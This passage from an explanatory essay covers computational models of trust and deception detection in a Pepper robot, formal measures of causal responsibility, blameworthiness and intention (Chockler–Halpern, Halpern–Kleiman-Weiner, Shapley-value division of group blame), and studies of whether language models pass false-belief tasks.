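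The robot's choices also depend less on the informant's belief than the description suggests. Once the robot has the tip, the belief node has no further effect on where it looks, so a programmer could delete the node without changing any choice. A beta score would work as well. After six wrong tips it stands at 1 ÷ 8, or 0.125, and a program that looked in the other place whenever the score fell below a half would find the sticker every time. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) discusses a statistical model of sources that explicitly represents "anti-reliability", the property of a source that is wrong more often than right. The immature robot has the same figures for the tricker as for the helper. Its record has evidently lost the fact that the tips were wrong, which is a more basic failure than misreading a motive.

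### How past treatment affects strangers

When the robot meets someone new, it draws five episodes from its memories of other people, adds a mirror image of each with the two places swapped, and builds its network for the stranger from these ten. Memories fade with time, but surprising ones carry more weight. If someone who had always helped tricks the robot, that episode can go into the pool it draws from two or three times.

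In simulations, Vinanzi and colleagues introduced the robot to eight informants, in mixtures ranging from all helpers to all trickers. After each mixture, they generated 100 networks for a newcomer. The robot tended to trust the newcomer if its earlier experiences were mostly good and to distrust them if those experiences were mostly bad. The researchers compare this to a stage of infancy in which, according to the psychologist Erik Erikson, children learn trust or mistrust from the care they get.

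They also call the robot's first impression a "prejudice", which fits because the impression comes from other people's conduct. Their robot changes its mind about someone when the good episodes come to outnumber the bad or the reverse, so a stranger who started with ten tricks carried over from other people would have to give eleven honest tips before the robot followed one. The beta rule starts every newcomer at 0.5, which ignores anything that could be learned about strangers in general from other people's conduct but doesn't penalize anyone for what somebody else did.

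### Telling a lie from a mistake

So far a tally has done as well as the robot. To see what a model of a mind could add, suppose two informants have each given six wrong tips. One saw where the sticker was each time and lied. The other is honest, but each time someone moved the sticker after she looked, as Maxi's mother moved the chocolate. Both have a beta score of 0.125. Now both watch someone place the sticker, and nobody moves it. The robot should follow the honest informant's next tip and ignore the liar's, but it can't tell them apart by their scores.

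*Knowledge, Trust, Security and Covertness In Massively Distributed Social Platforms* (2021) separates trust in someone's competence, which concerns whether they know what is true, from trust in their integrity, which concerns whether they say it. A model that can pass the test has to keep the two apart. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built one to explain how children choose whom to learn words from. It gives an informant knowledge, helpfulness and a hidden belief. Applied to the sticker game, it works like this:

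P(tip | place, knowledge, helpfulness) = the sum, over each belief the informant might have, of P(tip | belief, helpfulness) × P(belief | knowledge, place)

A knowledgeable informant believes the truth, and an ignorant one has a random belief about which place is right. A helpful informant tends to point to the place they believe is right, and an unhelpful one to point elsewhere. Bayes' rule then lets a machine infer an informant's knowledge and helpfulness from their tips, much as it was used to infer what the nurse knew and wanted from her action.

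Across four experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the choices of four-year-olds. In one experiment, an experimenter warned children that a puppet always told lies. The puppet looked under two cups and pointed to one, and the four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77 per cent of the time. Three-year-olds still followed the puppet. Shafto and colleagues reproduced this by giving the model a stronger initial assumption that people are helpful (0.9, compared with 0.6 for the four-year-olds), though they accept that the three-year-olds may not have known what "liar" meant. In a 2017 study of a wider age range, Eaves and Shafto again found that reasoning about informants' intentions develops while reasoning about their knowledge hardly changes.

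A simplified version of the model, applied to the sticker game, can distinguish guessing from lying, which a tally of errors cannot. In this version, knowledge and helpfulness are fixed traits, each with a prior probability of 0.6, and informants act on their aims 95% of the time. An informant who is wrong three times out of six is then almost certainly guessing (0.99), and the model's estimate of their helpfulness stays at 0.6 because guesses are not evidence of motive. If an informant is wrong all six times, the probability that they knew the answers and lied is 0.97.

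But the honest informant in the test was wrong six times out of six, so the model would classify her as a liar too. It has no way to represent someone who is consistently misinformed. Suppose we add that possibility, and give an informant a 0.6 probability of being well informed, 0.3 of guessing, and 0.1 of being misinformed. After six wrong tips, the probability of a knowing lie is 0.78 and that of an honest mistake is 0.20. As with the nurse, the priors still determine which explanation is more likely. The lie was four times as likely as the honest mistake before the first tip, and a hundred more wrong tips wouldn't change that ratio.

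What does change it is evidence about what the informant saw. If the robot watched someone move the sticker behind her back, it knows that she was misinformed. A misinformed liar would have pointed away from the place she believed in, and so would have given the right answer by accident. Her six wrong tips therefore become strong evidence that she is honest. These are the probabilities that each informant's next tip will be right, once they have seen where the sticker is:

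| What the robot saw during the first six trials | Beta score | Model of belief and intention |
|---|---|---|
| The informant knew where the sticker was | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Someone moved the sticker after the informant looked | 0.125 | 0.95 |

The exact values come from assuming that people act on their aims 95 times in 100. The gap between the rows doesn't depend on that exact rate, as long as people usually act on their aims.

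People seem to draw on similar evidence. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, argue that young children make these decisions by understanding how knowledge causes action. *Developmental shifts in the use of accuracy and calibration* (2026) finds that adults consider both how often informants have been right and whether their confidence matched what they knew, while four-year-olds consider only how often they were right. An adult would therefore have had a reason to keep listening to the honest informant if she had said each time that she wasn't sure.

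### Whether Pepper can tell them apart

The robot built by Vinanzi and colleagues cannot distinguish trickery from innocent error, although they write that estimating the informant's belief allows it to. Whenever a tip is wrong, the mature robot records that the informant believed the opposite of what they said, so it stores every honest mistake as a deception. The experiment could not reveal this flaw because the informants placed the sticker themselves and could hardly be wrong about where it was.

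The mature robot would give the honest informant's tip in our test a probability of 0.35 and look in the other place. It would do the same even after watching her see the sticker, because its network has no link between the sticker's location and the informant's belief. The immature robot would be right about what she had believed, but only because it treats everyone as sincere.

The repair doesn't look difficult. The robot already has a camera on the table, and could record where each person last saw the sticker instead of guessing what they believe from whether their tip was right. The network would need a link from what the informant saw to what they believe, and a separate variable for whether they want to help. Both changes are similar to the food-truck model, which inferred what a student believed partly from what he could see. Following someone's line of sight around a table is manageable,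 but it would be much harder to know what a nurse had read or what a colleague had told her.

### Trust models in teams and networks

Most later work on trust between people and robots is about people's trust in the robot. In *ToP-ToM* (2023), a robot playing a card game of deception estimates how far its human teammate trusts it. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), only the humans have beliefs about trust. One exception is *A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind* (Patacchiola and Cangelosi, 2022), which continues the work behind Pepper and in which the robot still judges whether to trust its informants.

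Judging people by a model of their minds also risks misreading their character, which a tally can't do. Smith and Zhang, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), studied robots that infer how people feel about risk. In simulations and in studies with people, a wrong inference badly damaged both the robot's performance and its trustworthiness.

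Some security software now combines a trust score with inferences about users' intentions. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes a system that watches for employees who misuse their access to a company's computers. If someone runs an unusual query, one part of the system may infer that the goal is to steal data, which adds to the evidence for raising an alert. Each user's trust score ranges from 0.10 to 0.95. It falls by a fixed amount when an alert proves correct and rises when the alert proves false.

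The system infers intentions when it decides whom to suspect, but its trust score doesn't record them. A correct alert can mean malice or merely a broken rule, and the description mentions no smaller penalty for breaking a rule by mistake. An employee who copied files to the wrong folder could end up with the same score as one who stole them, and the system would watch both more closely. That makes sense for the thief, but the other employee might only need to be told which folder to use.

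*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in networks where AI agents hand tasks to one another and to people. It proposes replacing the single reputation score with a portfolio of credentials for different kinds of task, which fits Castelfranchi and Falcone's view that trust is always trust for some goal. Low-trust agents would work under spending caps and compulsory oversight. Audits would also have to distinguish an agent that failed to carry out its task from one that received malicious instructions. A portfolio of past results would not be enough to make this distinction, for the same reason that a beta score can't separate the two informants.

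Clever deceivers are a problem for all of these models. The liars in Pepper's experiment lie every time, but Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that real ones sometimes tell the truth in order to deceive. If a tricker gave six honest tips and saved the lie for a more valuable sticker, the mature robot would follow the seventh tip, just as eBay's buyers might have trusted the men with the painting because of their good ratings. To catch this, a program has to consider what the informant expects it to conclude from the honest tips and what the informant could gain by lying later. People don't do this reliably either. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports research in which a Bayesian model of the adviser's mind best captured how people weigh advice, but also research in which listeners failed to guard against speakers who anticipated their reasoning.

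*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points to defences that model several levels of such reasoning. It also points to a way of avoiding the problem: under the right conditions, a designer can set the rules of an exchange so that telling the truth is each participant's best option. For example, a market might hold a seller's payment until an expert has examined the painting. The buyer then doesn't need to judge the seller's motives, just as the employer doesn't need to judge the cashier's while the camera is running.

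## How a machine can compute moral responsibility

To judge who is responsible for a harm, a machine needs a model of what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and a model of what that person knew and wanted. Computer scientists often represent what would have happened with a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations that define how each variable depends on the others.

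Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain these models with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. The simplest model has three variables, each 1 for yes or 0 for no: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters. One equation connects them by making the bottle shatter if either Suzy or Billy throws.

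To find out what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown, a program sets the variable for her throw to 0, leaves everything else alone and solves the equation again. The bottle still shatters because Billy also threw. What lawyers call the but-for test therefore wrongly implies that Suzy didn't cause the damage.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a more permissive test. An act is an actual cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some contingency, such as Billy not throwing his rock. By this test, Suzy's throw is a cause. In the three-variable model, Billy's throw is also a cause, because it would have mattered if Suzy hadn't thrown and the model doesn't include whose rock hit the bottle.

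A better model adds a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. In its equations, Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't hit first. Halpern and Pearl also require that the act still produce the outcome when the program resets any of the steps in between to their real values. Billy's throw fails this requirement, so it isn't a cause. If Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, but the program resets "Billy's rock hits" to its real value of 0, the bottle stays whole.

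The throws are the same in both models, so whether Billy shares the responsibility depends on which variables the modeller included. A hospital's program could likewise wrongly hold two nurses responsible for harm that only one of them caused, if each had prepared the wrong drug and the program's records didn't show who gave it.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Actual causation is all or nothing. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory, just as each of the six is after a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern think the voters in the close election bear more responsibility, and they measure it like this:

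degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of changes to the facts that would make the outcome depend on the act. After a 6–5 win, any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 win, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0. These are degrees of causal responsibility, since the formula does not include what the voters believed or wanted.

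Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on the model. With three variables it is 1/2, because one change (Billy not throwing) makes her throw decisive. In the model that records the hits it is 1, because the program can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and then the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. But that means imagining that Billy throws and misses despite his perfect aim. Chockler and Halpern point out that a modeller can exclude such unreasonable contingencies, and then Suzy's degree returns to 1/2.

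Degrees of causal responsibility don't have to add up to 1. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, note that this fits legal practice, since courts don't shorten a murderer's sentence just because there were other murderers. They also apply the formula to a siege in London, where three police marksmen shot a barrister who had aimed a shotgun at the police. Any of the three wounds would have killed him. Each marksman's degree of responsibility for the death is 1/3, and the barrister's is 1, because nobody would have fired if he had not aimed. An inquest ruled the shots lawful, so a degree of causal responsibility isn't a degree of blame.

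To get closer to blame, Chockler and Halpern bring in the agent's epistemic state, meaning the situations the agent considers possible and how probable each one is. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility the agent should expect to have, given those probabilities:

degree of blame = the sum, over each situation, of P(situation) × degree of responsibility in it

Ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman who holds it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with live bullets had been wrongly certain that his were blanks, his responsibility would still be 1 and his blame would be 0.

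Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that moral judgment also depends on people's intentions and on what else they could have done. In the military example from Yu and colleagues, the platoon leader and the soldier both knew about the workers. If nobody else would have fired, each has a degree of blame of 1, although only the platoon leader could have spared the workers without disobeying an order.

### The chance of harm and the cost of avoiding it

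Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what an agent did with each thing the agent could have done instead. Their version of an epistemic state includes how much the agent values each outcome, as well as the agent's probabilities. If the agent did a, and a′ is an alternative, the difference the choice made to the chance of a bad outcome is:

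δ = P(outcome if the agent does a) − P(outcome if the agent does a′)

If the result is negative, δ counts as 0. But δ isn't enough to determine blame. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and Tom died. Then δ is 1, the highest possible value, yet few people would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce the blame when the alternative would have cost more than what the agent did:

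blameworthiness = the maximum, over all alternatives a′, of δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) ÷ N

The function c gives the expected cost of an act, which can include effort, time, emotional strain and danger. N is a number larger than any of these costs. If the alternative costs no more than what the agent did, blameworthiness equals δ. As the extra cost approaches N, blameworthiness approaches 0. The program makes this calculation for every alternative and keeps the highest result, so one effective, low-cost precaution is enough to make someone blameworthy, even if all their other options were useless or dangerous.

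The score always measures blame for a particular outcome. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if a man does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. If he does nothing when pulling the lever would have been no burden to him, his blameworthiness is 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

The same formula applies to the nurse who took a bottle from the usual place after the pharmacy had swapped the drugs. Assume that an investigator has already inferred that she meant to help and didn't know about the swap. She used the bottle without reading its label. By her own estimate, the probability of harm was 0.05 if she didn't read the label and 0.01 if she did. Reading it costs 1, not reading it costs 0, and N is 10:

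(0.05 − 0.01) × (10 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.036

But the ward's rules required her to read the noticeboard before her shift. If she had, she would have known that the usual place held the wrong drug, and would have put the probability of harm at 0.9 without reading the label:

(0.9 − 0.01) × (10 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.801

Now suppose that the patient is in danger and every second counts, so that stopping to read the label costs 8. The table gives her blameworthiness in each case:

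| Probabilities used | Reading the label costs 1 | Reading the label costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| Those she should have had | 0.801 | 0.178 |

The nurse's duty to read the board makes the difference between the rows.

By design, none of these figures depends on whether the patient came to harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness, intention and actual causation as separate components of moral responsibility, and they leave open how to combine them. By their measure, Grace is equally blameworthy whether the powder she thinks is poison kills her co-worker or turns out to be sugar. Young and Saxe found that people blame the successful poisoner more, so the formula is closer to people's judgments of how wrong an act was than to their judgments of blame.

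The word "blameworthiness" is also misleading, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit, and they say that others might call what the formula measures "responsibility" instead. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one scores 1 for that one person's death, because leaving the lever alone would have prevented it. Unlike the path model of blame, the formula does not account for a good justification. A machine that judged people by this score alone would treat the rescuer as fully to blame.

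### Whether the agent intended the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention is, roughly, whether the agent would still have acted if the act could not have affected the outcome. To apply the test, a program assumes that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value.

In their main example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with a woman called Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 to Louis. Sibella's death is worth nothing to him, and going to jail is worth −200. Suppose Louis thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of going to jail if he plants the bomb. Planting it is then worth 100 − 20, or 80, while going home is worth 0.

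If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 100 by going home and only 80 by planting the bomb, so he would go home. He therefore intended to kill Rufus. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb, so her death was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

The simple test fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, planting the bomb would still be worth 80, against 50 for going home, so Louis would still plant it. The same is true of Sibella, so by this test he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by having the program find the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. If both deaths were certain, going home would be worth 100, and Louis would go home. Neither death is enough alone, so the smallest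 set contains both, which means he intended both.

They add that an intended result has to be the best one the agent thought possible, which handles cases where things go wrong. For example, a surgeon operates on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon acted to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death, because the surgeon thought the patient could survive.

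The nurse didn't intend harm either, because she would have had just as much reason to give the drug if it could not have harmed the patient. Yet her blameworthiness is 0.801 when calculated from the probabilities she should have had. It is useful to measure blameworthiness and intention separately, because high blameworthiness without an intention to harm is roughly what people mean by negligence.

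Cases where someone intends harm but has a low score are harder to judge. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example, Black wants Smith dead and is ready to persuade Jones to kill him, but Jones poisons Smith without any persuasion. If Black was certain to succeed, the poisoning made no difference to the chance of Smith's death, so Jones has a blameworthiness of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and argue that nobody could be certain of Black's success. But if Black had a 95% chance of succeeding, Jones would still score at most 0.05, and few juries would excuse the poisoning for that reason. A machine would need a rule for weighing Jones's intention against his score, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions don't provide.

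Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on the modeller's moral views. In another of their examples, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or save George and keep the shoes clean, and he saves George. If the program compares this only with doing nothing, it finds that he intended to save George but not to protect his shoes. If it also compares this with saving Tom and Jim, it finds that he intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the act that society regards as the moral choice among the alternatives. That gives a sensible answer here, but the program then needs a moral judgment before it can work out what the man intended.

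### What the formula leaves to judgment

The nurse's score depends most on whose probabilities the investigator uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give good reasons for not always using the agent's own. A drunk driver may honestly believe that he is safe to drive, and a doctor may honestly believe that a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. The definition works with any probabilities and can't determine which are right, so someone has to decide what the agent should have known. A lawyer for the nurse could argue that the notice was badly placed and that no reasonable person would have seen it. If that argument succeeds, her score falls from 0.801 to 0.036.

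Costs raise a similar problem. Suppose a nurse is so lazy that reading labels has a cost of 9 for her. Her score, calculated from the probabilities she should have had, is only 0.089, so her laziness becomes an excuse. An investigator can avoid this by using a reasonable person's costs instead, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people will disagree about a reasonable person's probabilities and values.

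The score depends just as much on which alternatives are listed. In the emergency, the nurse scored 0.178 because stopping to read the label had such a high cost. Suppose a colleague beside her could have read it aloud at a cost of 2, with the same effect on safety. Her score would rise to 0.89 × 8 ÷ 10, or 0.712, because the investigator had thought of another option, even though nobody's beliefs or motives had changed. The score doesn't settle whether the nurse should have thought of that option in the few seconds she had.

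Adding alternatives can also produce absurd scores when the outcome is good. If Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, the formula gives Bob a score of 1 for Tom's survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure praise by comparing an act only with a default, such as doing nothing. They also require that the agent intended the good outcome, and they give more credit for acts that involve a greater sacrifice by the agent.

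The score also depends on N, which sets how much cost can excuse. N must be larger than the largest cost, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect it to vary with the situation and call the size of the discount somewhat subjective. In the emergency without the colleague, an N just above 8 would bring the nurse's score close to 0, and a very large N would bring it close to 0.89. A score of 0.178 therefore means little by itself. Scores are more useful for comparing two people under the same settings, or for finding exactly where two investigators disagree.

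### Blame in a group

The formula gives strange results when many people do harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman correctly expects that at least ten others will overfish, so he does too. His choice barely changes the chance that the fish die, so δ is close to 0. Under the formula, nearly every fisherman is therefore almost blameless, even though together they killed all the fish.

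Friedenberg and Halpern respond by scoring the group's blameworthiness first. They compare the chance of the bad outcome with what it would have been if the group had coordinated, for instance by fining anyone who overfished. They then discount for the cost of coordinating, much as the original formula discounts for the cost of an alternative. The group's blameworthiness is low if the fishermen had no common language, which would have made coordination very costly, and high if they could easily have agreed on fines.

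Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's score among its members using the Shapley value, a rule from the mathematics of cooperation. In the calculation, members join the group one at a time, in every possible order. Each new member adds to what the group could have done, and so to its blameworthiness. A member's share is the average amount they add across all the orders. This is the only rule under which the shares add up to the group's score, a member's name makes no difference, and a member who adds more to every possible group never gets a smaller share. If the 100 fishermen are alike and the group's score is 1, each gets 0.01.

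Friedenberg and Halpern also work through a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees that it should pass, but five members vote no for reasons of their own and it fails. Members could have put pressure on one another to vote yes, and they could have changed their own votes at some cost. Each row of the table uses the beliefs and costs of one member:

| Member | Blameworthiness of the committee | Member's share |
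|---|---|---|
| Voted no, and switching would have cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Voted no, and switching would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The member who could have switched votes more easily gets more blame, which seems right. Even the member who voted yes gets a little, because she could have put pressure on the others.

Dividing blame like this is less convincing when each person could have prevented the harm alone. The pharmacist could have telephoned the ward about the swap, and the nurse could have read the label. Suppose either precaution would have cut the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.01 at a cost of 1. Each person scores 0.801 when judged separately. The group also scores 0.801, because one precaution would have been enough, and the Shapley value gives each person half of that, or about 0.4. The nurse's share is halved because the pharmacist was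 careless too. That may be a sensible way to divide damages, but it is an odd measure of how much blame she deserves.

Some philosophers think that a group's blame can't always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them. Lagnado and colleagues cite Michael Zimmerman, who argues that several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together. On either view, the individual shares don't have to add up to the group's score.

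### How well the models match people's judgments

Several experiments have compared models of this kind with people's judgments. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) evaluated an earlier version of the intention test. In their experiment, 100 people recruited online read 11 versions of a story in which a man called Hank throws a switch to divert a runaway trolley. The people on the two tracks were one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to save those on the main track.

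The model uses inverse planning to infer what Hank wants from what he does. It starts with a low probability that he wants anyone dead, and allows that he may value loved ones more than strangers. It then checks which outcomes his choice depended on. Its rating of permissibility depends mostly on how likely it is that he intended harm, and less on the number of lives saved or lost. Overall, the model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's answers. A version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

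That is a very close match, but the eleven stories differ only in who is on which track, and the parameters could be adjusted to fit them. Hank also knows exactly what the switch will do. The experiment therefore supports the account of intention but doesn't test cases of ignorance or carelessness, like the nurse's.

Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues studied how credit and blame depend on what observers expected in *Lucky or clever?* (2018). They had 83 people assign credit or blame on a scale from 0 to 100. About half judged goalkeepers who knew which side a striker favoured and had to guess which way he would shoot. The rest judged game-show contestants who had to guess where a two-coloured spinner would land. In both games, people gave more blame for a wrong guess the less likely it had been to succeed. When a guess was right but had been unlikely to succeed, goalkeepers got more credit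 and contestants got less.

Gerstenberg and colleagues explain the difference by what the guess reveals about the person. A goalkeeper who dives to the unlikely side and saves the ball may be good at reading strikers. Hardly anyone can read a spinner, so a contestant who bets on the unlikely colour has probably just made a bad choice and been lucky. Their model adds together two quantities:

- how much the act changes an observer's expectation of the person's future performance
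- how close the act came to being decisive, measured by Chockler and Halpern's 1 ÷ (k + 1)

The best-fitting model across three experiments gave them equal weight. In one experiment, people also held agents more responsible when a different choice would have changed the outcome.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula has no term for what an act reveals about character. A machine meant to predict people's verdicts would need such a term, but including it could lead to unfair results. Suppose an observer already expects little of a careless nurse. Another mistake barely lowers that expectation, so a model with this term predicts less blame for her than for a careful nurse who makes the same mistake. Gerstenberg and colleagues note that the result depends on the standard of comparison. An observer who compared both nurses with a reasonable nurse would not give the careless one this advantage.

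Lagnado and colleagues found that the 1 ÷ (k + 1) rule, which measures only how close someone came to changing the result, also needs to include how important that person seemed beforehand. For example, each member of a team is critical from the start if everyone has to pass a test for the team to win, but not if one pass is enough. Their experiment varied both factors, and the results supported a model that combines them. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reported three earlier experiments in which blame also depended on how many different ways of changing the other members' results would have made someone's performance decisive, whereas the rule includes only the way that needs the fewest changes.

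The role of luck is less clear. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev (2010), in *The dice are cast*, had people judge players who each chose one of three dice to roll for their team. Better dice cost more, so the choice of die showed how much a player meant to contribute, and the roll determined how much they did. Both affected how responsible people held the players, but more participants relied on the choice than on the roll. This result fits a score like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which ignores the actual outcome, better than the results from Young and Saxe's poisoning stories do. But the outcome may have mattered less because losing a dice game is a much smaller harm than a death.

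### Learning the model from data

In all these examples, a researcher wrote down the variables, probabilities and costs by hand. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) describes a system that learns them from records of situations, decisions and outcomes, and then applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. The number of possible situations doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so the system lets a user add logical rules that exclude impossible combinations. In a test on the diagnosis and treatment of lung cancer, these rules reduced the number of combinations from 4,096 to 52.

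If the records don't include how much people value each outcome, the system infers it from their choices. It assumes that people choose an option in proportion to its expected value. Hammond and Belle tested the system on three sets of data:

- **Lung cancer.** They generated artificial records from a published medical strategy. The system recovered the strategy well, and it gave more blame for relying on a less accurate scan alone than for relying on a more accurate test.
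- **Managing a team.** In a game with more than 1,000 players, there was no clear link between how often players used a strategy and how happy they were with the result. The values that the system learned mostly copied how often each outcome occurred.
- **Trolley problems.** In a small survey with 30 scenarios, the system's most probable decision always matched the majority's. The values it learned for each person's life also closely matched how often that person survived, but both came from the same choices, so this is weak evidence.

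Hammond and Belle checked only that the blame scores were zero where they should be and higher where one would expect. They did not ask anyone how much blame people deserved, so the study shows that a machine can learn the quantities in the formula, but it does not show that the resulting scores are good judgments of blame.

Learning values from behaviour is also risky for a machine that judges behaviour. If most nurses on a ward skip reading the label, a system that assumes people choose what they value will infer that skipping it has a high value and that reading it is burdensome. It will then assign less blame for skipping it, and the more common the bad habit is, the less blame it will assign.

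### When one act follows another

Real accidents usually involve several decisions, each of which changes what people can do next. Friedenberg and Halpern allow each person only one act and leave sequences of acts for later work. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that their framework can handle sequences if the program compares whole strategies instead of single acts. That works in principle, but the number of strategies grows quickly with the number of steps. A person with three options at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible sequences of acts, and two such people have about 3.5 billion combinations.

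Judging a single step of a plan can also be misleading. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a trolley that is heading for one person. Throwing a switch sends it towards five people instead, but a second switch can then send it down an empty track. Someone who plans to throw both switches looks like a murderer if an observer considers only the first. The model avoids this mistake by inferring the intention behind the whole plan.

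*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) examines how to divide blame among several agents who act over time, and draws on the same branch of mathematics as the Shapley value. Friedenberg and Halpern also describe work by Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which the damage one person does depends on what others did earlier. They found that its results seemed to agree well with some past rulings.

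People may judge responsibility differently. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants tended to blame the second agent in the chain more for a victim's death, even though they thought the death would have been less likely without the first. They put the chance that the victim would still have died at 15 per cent without the first agent and 23 per cent without the second. If the same is true in hospitals, people would blame the nurse who gave the drug more than the pharmacist who failed to telephone, even when the Shapley value gives them equal shares.

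## Whether language models track what others believe or find shortcuts

Calculating blame with a formula requires knowing what the nurse believed, and in most work on such formulas a researcher enters that by hand. A language model might be able to infer this from an incident report or witness statements. It would have to track what each person saw and was told, and detect when one of them lacked a fact that the reader has. Researchers disagree about whether language models do this or have only learned which answers usually go with stories that have a familiar structure.

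### The popcorn bag

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, review the early evidence. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave eleven language models two kinds of false-belief task. In one, an object moves while a character is away. In the other, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. It is unlikely to have memorised the answers because, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote all forty tasks for the study. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged unplanned in language models or the classic tests don't measure it. James Strachan and others later found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false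 beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, still answered that she would believe the bag held chocolate. It had apparently learned to associate a wrong label with a false belief. A model that used the same shortcut to assign blame would excuse someone who served poison from a jar marked "sugar", even if that person could see through the glass that the contents were bright blue.

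Failing the altered task doesn't prove that a model can't represent beliefs. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, point out that a model also has to know what transparency implies. They add that Strachan's team found people did worse on the altered versions too, though not nearly as badly as the models. The wording can also mislead. If a story adds that Sam can't smell or taste the popcorn, a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam can rely only on the label.

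Later models do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave the standard false-belief stories to several models from 2025, and Grok-3-mini made the only error, on a second-order question. They also wrote fourteen new altered items, since Ullman's might have been in the models' training data. Claude scored 10 out of 14 when it reasoned at length before answering and 7 when it didn't.

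In one of the new items, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without extended reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, noting that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more likely to find an answer it could already reach, rather than giving it a new ability.

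Four of the fourteen items were too hard for almost every model. Two of them involve a transparent container, and on these GPT-5 earned half marks while the others earned none. In the other two, an object ends up on top of something instead of inside it. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is at school Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude's reasoning described this as a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although he could see the flower as soon as he came in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve these items by picturing the room, which is harder to do from words alone. The flower story is a doubtful test because many people might also say that Adu would go to the chest, but the failures on the transparent-container items are harder to dismiss.

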